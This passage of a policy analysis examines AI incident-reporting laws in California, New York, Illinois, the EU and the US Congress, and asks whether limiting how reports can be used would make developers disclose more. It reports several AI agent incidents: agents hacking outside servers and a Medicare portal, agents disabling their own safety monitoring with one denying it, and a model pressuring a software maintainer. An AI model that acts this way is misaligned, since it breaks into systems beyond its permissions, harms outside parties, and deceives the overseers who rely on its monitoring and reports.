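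But the Attorney General also criticises OpenAI for what it did not disclose. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Another company reading the complaint could conclude that OpenAI should have said less at the start or more once the state asked.

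OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). It also said that it had worked constructively with the Attorney General's office to share information and would continue to.

### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

A month after the hack, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to protect the models with stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

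OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of these incidents, under which the law would cover conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). That probably describes the Hugging Face hack. It would cover the example incident only if the agent could also have exposed confidential information on the servers it damaged. It would not cover an attack on the developer's own systems, although California alleges that OpenAI's agents carried out one of those too.

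The coverage describes a duty to monitor for incidents but doesn't specify what a report to the state should contain. It also mentions no request for a limit on how reports can be used, or for any other legal protection for companies that report. If developers had to report these incidents under the existing system, the emergency office could pass each report to the Attorney General. OpenAI was therefore asking for a change that could increase its own legal risk from reporting. It may have thought that asking for immunity a month after the hack would look self-serving.

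OpenAI's request may also have had a commercial motive. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) cites an expert who said the new rules might hold back competitors. OpenAI said its stronger security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and smaller companies may find such costs harder to absorb.

In November, the California governor's office released recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent safety testing and let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. The announcement does not mention protecting companies from having their reports used against them.

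### Other agent incidents

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by 16 October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, so the public learned of many of them months after they happened. If the figure OpenAI gave the Attorney General uses the same definition, the company had published fewer than a quarter of its incidents. The definitions may differ, because the larger count covers every loss of control during testing, perhaps including minor ones.

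On 20 October, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, as ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). These cases are closer to SB 53's deception category than most of the others, but OpenAI could argue that they did not materially increase the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI may have reported them confidentially to the emergency office, in which case the public would not know.

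Journalists exposed at least one other case. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the hijacking either. Because the website was German, Article 55 of the AI Act may have required OpenAI to report the incident, if it caused serious harm and the Act's exclusion for testing did not apply.

#### The Australian Medicare portal

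In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By November, the government was planning tighter rules.

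None of the four instruments requires a developer to inform a government outside its own jurisdiction. SB 53 probably did not require a report to California either, since nobody was hurt. It is unclear when OpenAI discovered the breach, so the three-month gap does not prove that it hid what it knew. The gap may still have hurt OpenAI's reputation about as much as concealment would have.

California's lawsuit probably also refers to the breach, since it mentions attacks by OpenAI's agents on foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. The state uses these attacks to support its argument that Hugging Face was not an isolated case.

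#### The UK test

In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cybersecurity safeguards off. The model attacked a real software project and tried to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

UK AISI and Anthropic both published accounts of the cybertesting incident in October. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". No British authority appears to have penalised the company. But Anthropic had little wrongdoing of its own to admit, because a government body had run the test and chosen its settings. UK AISI is also not a regulator and cannot fine anyone, so its relationship with Anthropic is weak evidence of how an enforcer would treat a company that reported its own mistake.

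### The Midas Project's complaints

In 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. Both times, it compared OpenAI's published promises with what the company had published about its models, so it did not need an incident report.

The February complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had promised in its safety framework to use special safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said the model had reached the high-risk threshold, but OpenAI had released it without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

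The September complaint was broader. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, which commits it to assess each new model for four risks:

- cyber offence;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control.

OpenAI must assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that The Midas Project found no tiers in the safety documents for three later releases. OpenAI had instead assessed those models under an older framework. That framework does not include loss of control, the risk that the Hugging Face incident had made most prominent.

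OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It described the older framework as the foundation of its approach, and the new one as an explanation of how its practices fit specific regulations. This distinction is a weak defence if OpenAI promised a step in the new framework and did not take it. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers without publishing them, but SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

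If the Midas Project is right, the maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations. For three releases with four risks each, it would be $3 million if each release counts as one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier counts separately.

The Attorney General does not appear to have acted publicly on either complaint. His November lawsuit accuses OpenAI of breaking its own policies, but the accusation concerns the security of its tests, not missing risk tiers. Companies that report little may still face complaints, because outsiders can look for violations of a specific framework even when no incident has occurred.

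### No known penalties under the four instruments

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have imposed a penalty under any of the four instruments, whether for an underlying violation or for failing to report.

New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force, and Article 73 of the EU AI Act probably has no practical effect yet. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August. California's SB 53 has been in force all year, but it defines a critical safety incident narrowly, and according to the state's Office of Emergency Services, the year's best-known case did not qualify.

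California brought the main enforcement action of 2026, its lawsuit against OpenAI, under older laws that have no special rules on incident reports. A limit in SB 53 on how incident reports can be used would have protected OpenAI from the lawsuit only if it had also covered voluntary disclosures and claims under other statutes.

### Disclosure or silence

Arnold and Llerena warned in July that as long as reporting stayed almost entirely voluntary, companies that offered information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. OpenAI's experience fits that prediction, since it published many incidents and California sued it.

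But disclosure alone did not lead to a lawsuit. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their agents had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and California does not appear to have sued either of them. The Medicare breach had minor direct effects but caused a political dispute, partly because the government heard about it so late. In its complaint, California treats OpenAI's alleged refusal to provide information as a reason for going to court.

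These cases differ in too many other ways to settle the matter. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company for about two and a half days, and the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI did. California might have sued over an attack on that scale no matter what OpenAI said. Anthropic and Meta may not have been sued because their incidents were less serious, because they cooperated more, or because the Attorney General has not finished looking at them.

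Companies that successfully hide an incident are also missing from the evidence. KQED pointed out that developers that had revealed no escapes by July might still have had some. Suppose ten companies have similar incidents. Five disclose them, and authorities sue two. The other five stay silent, but journalists expose one, which authorities also sue. An observer would see lawsuits against 40% of the companies that disclosed and 100% of those known to have hidden an incident. But only 20% of all the silent companies were sued, so they faced a lower risk than the companies that disclosed.

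These cases also don't show how an enforcer would treat a mandatory report. OpenAI chose what to put in its blog posts and how far to let METR investigate, and it gave the Attorney General information when he was already investigating. Under SB 53, a developer has to describe a qualifying incident to the state within 15 days, possibly before anyone else knows about it. Even if a developer has filed such a report, outsiders may struggle to learn what followed, because the reports are confidential.

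## Whether limits on using reports would lead to more reporting

Limiting how reports can be used against developers would probably persuade some of them to report incidents they would otherwise hide, and to explain more about the causes. Experience in environmental law and aviation supports this, although it comes from thousands of factories and pilots rather than a handful of very large companies. It also suggests that this protection works best when people expect to be caught anyway.

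### Reporting compared with silence

The earlier calculation for California assumed that the Attorney General acts on every candid report. Suppose instead that a report admitting the skipped check leads to the full $1 million penalty half the time. Reporting then costs the developer $0.5 million on average. If the developer stays silent, it risks $2 million for the two violations, but only if someone finds out. At a 20% chance of discovery, silence costs $0.4 million on average, less than reporting. The two options cost the same at a 25% chance.

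In general, a company faces a lower expected penalty by staying silent when the chance of discovery is below *pV*/(*V* + *F*), where *p* is the chance of a penalty after reporting, *V* is the penalty for the underlying violation and *F* is the penalty for failing to report. The table shows how different rules would change that threshold.

| Rule | Average cost of reporting | Penalties if someone discovers a hidden incident | Silence is cheaper below |
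|---|---|---|---|
| California's current caps | $0.5 million | $2 million | 25% |
| A use limit that cuts the risk after reporting to 10% | $0.1 million | $2 million | 5% |
| Half the usual penalty for a violation the developer reports | $0.25 million | $2 million | 12.5% |
| A $9 million penalty for failing to report | $0.5 million | $10 million | 5% |

The use limit in the table leaves a 10% risk because an investigator who has read the report may still know which records to demand. Under a perfect limit, the Attorney General would be no more likely to prove the violation than if the developer had not reported. Staying silent would then never cost the developer less than reporting, because it adds the risk of a second penalty for failing to report.

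A larger penalty for failing to report could lower the threshold just as far, but it would not make reports more informative, because the developer could still file a bare report that omits the skipped check. If a candid report carries a 50% risk, the bare report costs the developer less when the Attorney General has less than a 50% chance of finding the omission. With the use limit, the bare report costs less only when that chance is below 10%.

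### What the calculation leaves out

Lawsuits can matter more than the state's penalty. In the server owner's case, admitting the skipped check added $1.2 million to the developer's expected costs, even though the owner would probably have learned of it anyway. This raises the cost of reporting to $1.7 million and the threshold to 85%. A use limit that binds only the Attorney General would lower the threshold to 65%, which still leaves a strong reason to stay silent. The limit would also have to cover private lawsuits to bring the threshold near 5%. In practice, a lawsuit would make it harder to hide the incident from the state.

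Whistleblowers, however, raise the expected cost of not reporting. If ten employees know about the incident and each independently has a 3% chance of telling the Attorney General, the chance that at least one does is about 26%. That is just high enough to make reporting cheaper than not reporting under California's current caps, if the developer faces no lawsuit.

Larger EU fines do not change the threshold if both penalties grow in proportion. A developer facing €100 million for the violation and €100 million for hiding it has the same 25% threshold. But it has much more money at stake, and a cautious company may prefer to report even when silence would cost slightly less on average. The effect on reputation is harder to estimate. A confidential report may never reach the newspapers, whereas an incident that journalists uncover months later can look like a cover-up.

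### The theory of self-reporting

The standard economic account, *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994), adds self-reporting to a model in which authorities catch only some offenders. It finds that self-reporting saves the authorities money, because they do not have to detect people who come forward, and reduces risk, because those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

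The penalty for a reported violation should be slightly below the average cost of staying silent. If silence costs the developer $400,000 on average, the state could charge $390,000 for a violation that the developer reports. The developer would report it to save $10,000, and skipping the check would remain almost as expensive as before.

On this theory, a company that reports gets a reduced penalty rather than immunity. The use limit in the table would cut the average cost of skipping a check from $0.4 million to $0.1 million, so developers would have less reason to run the check. Cooperation credit avoids much of this problem if the authority sets the reduction correctly. To do that, the authority has to estimate how often companies get away with hiding violations, which is difficult because it does not see the violations that stay hidden. Article 99 of the AI Act does not specify how large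 the reduction should be.

In *Remediation and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (1999), Robert Innes added that offenders who come forward can repair the damage sooner. This may be the best economic argument for protecting AI incident reports. If a deceptive agent is still running, learning of it a month earlier could be worth far more to the public than collecting a $1 million penalty.

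These models generally assume that offenders know what they have done. A developer may not know that it skipped a check until it investigates, and the threat of penalties gives it a reason not to look closely. A limit on how reports can be used would reduce the legal risk of investigating.

### Evidence from environmental law

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered lower penalties to companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. Its penalties normally have two parts, one that takes back what the company saved by breaking the law and one that reflects the seriousness of the offence. Under the agency's Audit Policy, a company can avoid the second part entirely if it found the violation through a systematic audit, or have that part reduced by 75% if it found the violation another way.

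The company must generally disclose the violation within 21 days of discovering it and correct it within 60. The policy excludes repeat violations, violations that caused serious harm, and violations found through monitoring that the law already required.

Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, used data on disclosures to study which facilities used the policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced certain enforcement measures, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed.

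Another study raises doubts about whether the discount led companies to disclose serious violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more often concerned paperwork than emissions. An AI regulator with a similar policy might receive many disclosures about late documents but few about skipped safety checks.

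In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected them less. But the facilities chose to take part, so they may have been better managed from the start.

### Evidence from aviation

NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and other aviation workers on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA may not use the reports for enforcement unless they involve crimes or accidents. A pilot who inadvertently breaks a rule can generally avoid a penalty by filing a report within 10 days, if the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

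The FAA gave NASA the job of collecting pilots' safety reports so that pilots would not have to report themselves to the agency that could punish them. NASA normally passes on only anonymous information, but California's emergency office can send the Attorney General a report that names the developer.

NASA has received more than two million reports, so people are willing to use a reporting system with protections. Because the system has always had them, the total does not show how many reports people would have filed without protections.

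In 2001, Denmark passed a law protecting aviation staff from punishment for incidents they reported within 72 hours, except for accidents, sabotage and negligence due to drugs or alcohol. Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg, of the Danish air traffic control service, wrote in *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003) that controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before.

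That increase is too large to dismiss, but the use limit may not have caused all of it. Denmark also made it an offence not to report, promised confidentiality and encouraged staff to use the new system. There was no comparison group, and many of the extra reports may have been about minor matters.

### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

General assurances that persuade pilots and controllers to report may not persuade AI developers. Pilots and controllers worry about their own licences and jobs, and many of them make small mistakes in ordinary work. An AI developer is a company with a legal department, and it may go years without a critical safety incident. Its lawyers will read the exact wording of a use limit and advise it on the gaps.

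The EPA's policy is a closer comparison because it concerns companies, but it mainly rewards disclosures that the law did not already require, whereas AI incident reports are compulsory. Limiting how reports can be used would therefore have less effect on whether developers file clearly required reports than on whether they report borderline incidents and what they write about causes.

The chance of detection differs too. The EPA and state agencies inspect factories, and Short and Toffel's results suggest that this pressure encourages disclosure. California's Attorney General has no routine inspection programme for AI companies. A use limit on its own would therefore probably increase reporting less among AI companies in California than among factories that expect inspections.

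Bommasani and colleagues suggest that reporting systems may work better for risks that companies have a shared interest in exposing, or when governments add safe harbors or other incentives. A report that a company skipped a check embarrasses only that company, so it depends more on legal protection than a report of a weakness that affects every developer's models.

It may also be impossible to measure whether a use limit works. Suppose five developers together have ten qualifying incidents a year and normally report four. If they reported six in the year after the limit took effect, officials could not tell whether the limit or chance was responsible, especially since they would not know the total number of incidents.

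### Three examples of protective wording

The EU's NIS2 Directive, adopted in 2022, requires companies in important sectors to report significant cybersecurity incidents. Under the non-admission clause in Article 23, the "mere act of notification" must not expose a company to "increased liability", but an authority can still rely on what the notice contains.

Germany's Federal Data Protection Act goes further in limiting the use of breach notices. Section 43(4) allows their use in fine proceedings "only with the consent" of the company that filed them, and section 42(4) has a similar rule for criminal proceedings. German lawyers disagree about whether the limit also covers evidence found through a notice. The limit does not stop customers from using a notice in a claim for compensation.

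The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a US federal law of 2022, limits how both enforcers and private plaintiffs can use incident reports. The protections are in the U.S. Code section *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*. Federal, state and local governments may not regulate a company or bring an enforcement action against it using information "obtained solely through reporting directly to" the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). This limit does not apply to a government body that expressly allows companies to meet its reporting requirements by reporting to CISA.

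CIRCIA also bars anyone from using the report as evidence or demanding it in discovery, and the same applies to drafts and other records created solely to prepare it. Other records remain open to discovery, so a plaintiff can still ask for the logs.

It is too early to tell from CIRCIA whether such strong protection works. The final rule needed to start compulsory reporting was still awaiting White House review in November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

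If legislators added equivalent wording to the four AI instruments, the results would differ:

| Instrument | NIS2-style clause | German-style limit | CIRCIA-style limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A plaintiff could not treat the filing itself as proof of fault | The Attorney General could not cite the report to seek a penalty, but the server owner could use it to claim damages | Neither the Attorney General nor the server owner could use the report |
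| RAISE Act | The same as in California | DIGIT could refer a report, but the Attorney General could not cite it to seek a penalty | The Attorney General would need information from another source |
| Article 73 | Little help when the report describes an infringement of fundamental rights | No fine could rest on the report, but a recall could | A ban on using reports "to regulate" might also block recalls |
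| EU Code of Practice | Almost no change, because recital (j) already has similar wording | The Commission could not cite the root cause analysis to impose a fine | The analysis would also stay out of claims for compensation |

The German limit would matter most for signatories of the Code, because they have to explain which safeguards failed. But a voluntary code cannot limit the Commission's legal powers, so EU legislators would have to amend the AI Act, or the Commission would have to adopt a policy of restraint.

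### Objections to use limits

CIRCIA mostly protects companies that criminals have attacked. An AI developer reporting a critical safety incident may itself have caused the danger, so legislators have less reason to protect it. A limit like CIRCIA's could protect a company that deliberately disabled its monitoring to meet a release date.

In 1906, a federal judge ruled that executives of the large meatpacking companies could not face antitrust charges because they had given information to a government bureau investigating their industry. Critics called the ruling an "immunity bath". The case against the companies could continue, and Congress narrowed the immunity within months.

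One reply is to exclude the worst conduct from protection. The EU's aviation reporting rules do not protect people who acted with wilful misconduct or in serious disregard of an obvious risk. A similar exception for AI would deny protection to a developer that disabled its monitoring, but it would make protection harder to predict. If a manager skipped a check to save two days, the company's lawyers might not know whether an enforcer would call that gross negligence. They would probably advise the company to say as little as possible, and the state would get less candid reports of the incidents whose causes it most needs to know.

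A developer might also file a report to block a prosecution it expects. Suppose an employee tells the developer that the Attorney General has started asking about the skipped check. The developer could quickly disclose the skipped check in an incident report, then argue that all the state's evidence came from that report.

Most proposals address this by letting enforcers use evidence they found independently, such as test records from a whistleblower. The EPA's safeguard is simpler. It gives no discount for a violation the government had already discovered or was likely to discover anyway.

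When a use limit also covers leads, it can be hard to prove that evidence was found independently of the report. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors who charge someone after compelling their testimony under immunity must prove that the evidence came from a separate source. An appeals court applied that rule in 1990 when it set aside the convictions of Oliver North, a former White House aide who had testified to Congress under immunity about secret arms sales to Iran. It did so partly because his televised testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

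An agency enforcing AI law could reduce this risk by recording what it knew before a report arrived and assigning the case to staff who had not read the report. That would be easier in California, where reports first go to a separate office, than at the European Commission's AI Office, which has few technical investigators.

Victims, such as the owner of the damaged servers, can also complain that they never agreed to give up evidence so that the state could get better reports. Under CIRCIA's wording, the owner could not demand the report but could still obtain test records and question the developer's engineers under oath. The owner would lose a convenient summary but still have access to most of the underlying facts.

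The loss would be greater if the developer wrote its only root cause analysis for the report. Its lawyers might arrange this so that the analysis would count as a record created for the "sole purpose" of reporting. A court could reject their argument if engineers had also used the analysis to repair the system.

A narrower limit would meet some of these objections. It could stop the enforcer from citing the developer's explanation of the causes but still let it use the date, the harm and all existing records. The developer could then explain the skipped check with less fear, although an investigator could still use the explanation to decide where to look.

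### Federal proposals

Most proposals for AI incident reporting aim to get more information and do not protect the companies that supply it. *Trust but Verify* argues that California will have to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Coverage of OpenAI's proposed amendments to SB 53 also mentions no limit on how reports could be used.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, is a clear exception. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in June. In a press release (*Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*), his office argued that the United States had no clear, formal way to learn when something went wrong with advanced AI.

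The bill would require developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing or reasonably believing that a listed event occurred. The list includes a model's attempts to deceive its operators or get around safeguards, with no need to show that the risk of catastrophe increased. It also covers some near misses, where only luck or an outsider prevented serious harm, so the example incident would clearly qualify.

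Developers would have to describe any known "safeguard failure" and send further reports as they learned more. The developer in the example would have to report the skipped check once it knew that skipping it had contributed to the incident.

In return, the bill offers stronger protection than any of the four instruments:

- Nobody could use the report as evidence, or obtain it through discovery, in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer.
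- Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it.
- Sending a privileged document to the government would not waive the privilege.

The government could still use a report to prevent harm and to enforce the reporting duty. A company could also still be held liable based on information "obtained independently of the report". That wording suggests that the limit covers evidence found by following up on the report, as well as the report itself. The bill does not specify who would have to prove that information was obtained independently, and it has no exception for deliberate or grossly negligent conduct.

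The bill combines this protection with a penalty of up to $2 million for each day that a developer fails to report. If a developer hid the example incident for 30 days, it would risk $60 million for the missing report and another $1 million in California for the skipped check. With a 10% risk of paying the California penalty after reporting, hiding the incident would be cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery were below about 0.2%.

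The protection might work less well because the bill does not displace state laws. The developer would still have to report the incident to California, and the Attorney General could argue that the report to the state was independent of the federal one. California could prevent this by designating the federal law as a substitute for its reporting rules. New York would still require a copy of the federal report, and a court might have to decide whether the federal limit applied to the copy.

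The bill's prospects look uncertain. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists one Republican sponsor and shows the bill in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

The *FRONTIER Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The section that sets out these duties and penalties does not limit how enforcers may use a report.

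That section also requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. A truthful report could therefore prove a breach that carries a penalty of up to $1 million for each day it continued. If the developer in the example had left the check undone for 20 days, the maximum penalty would be $20 million. More officials could also read the report, since any state attorney general could opt in.

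The bill would require a report on any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face incident. The immunity it provides is for the independent organisations that would assess the largest developers. Someone harmed in a catastrophe could sue such an assessor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists sponsors from both parties. An analysis of the bill, *Congress moves at tech pace*, explains that it would override state law on three functions. If Congress displaced the state reporting rules without limiting how reports can be used, developers would file fewer reports about each incident, but what they wrote would be no better protected.

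Two other proposals from the summer of 2026 would require incident reports. The draft Great American AI Act closely follows the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would raise the maximum penalty to $1 million per violation per day (IAPP, *A view from DC*). The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran co-sponsored, would also let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down dangerous models (POLITICO, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026).

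### Illinois

Illinois adopted a frontier AI law after California and New York did, but did not include a limit on using reports. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The Attorney General, who enforces the law, therefore receives every report without needing a referral. The law exempts reports from public-records requests, but its sections on reporting and penalties neither limit how reports can be used nor provide that filing one is not an admission of fault. The maximum penalties match New York's, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

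The law also has a safe harbor for developers that comply by meeting a federal standard but, like California's, it does not stop reports from being used against the companies that file them. Wilson Sonsini says the standard must also match the state's rules on assessing catastrophic risk and on independent audits. Moran's bill requires no audits, so Illinois could not accept it as a substitute. A developer would still have to send Illinois a report that the Attorney General could use against it.

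Illinois instead makes violations harder to hide by requiring large frontier developers to hire independent auditors, the first state to do so. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed requires annual audits from 2028, and the auditor must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements. The developer must send the Attorney General a copy of the auditor's report, with any permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

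An audit could change the developer's choice even without a use limit. Suppose a candid report in Illinois has an 80% chance of leading to a $1 million penalty for the skipped check, or $0.8 million on average. Without an audit, a developer that stays silent has a 20% chance of owing $4 million ($1 million for the check and $3 million for the missing report), which also averages $0.8 million. Now suppose an audit raises the chance that the state learns of the skipped check to 60%, while the chance that it learns of the incident stays at 20%. Silence then costs an average of $0.6 million for the check plus $0.6 million for the missing report, or $1.2 million in total, so reporting costs the developer less.
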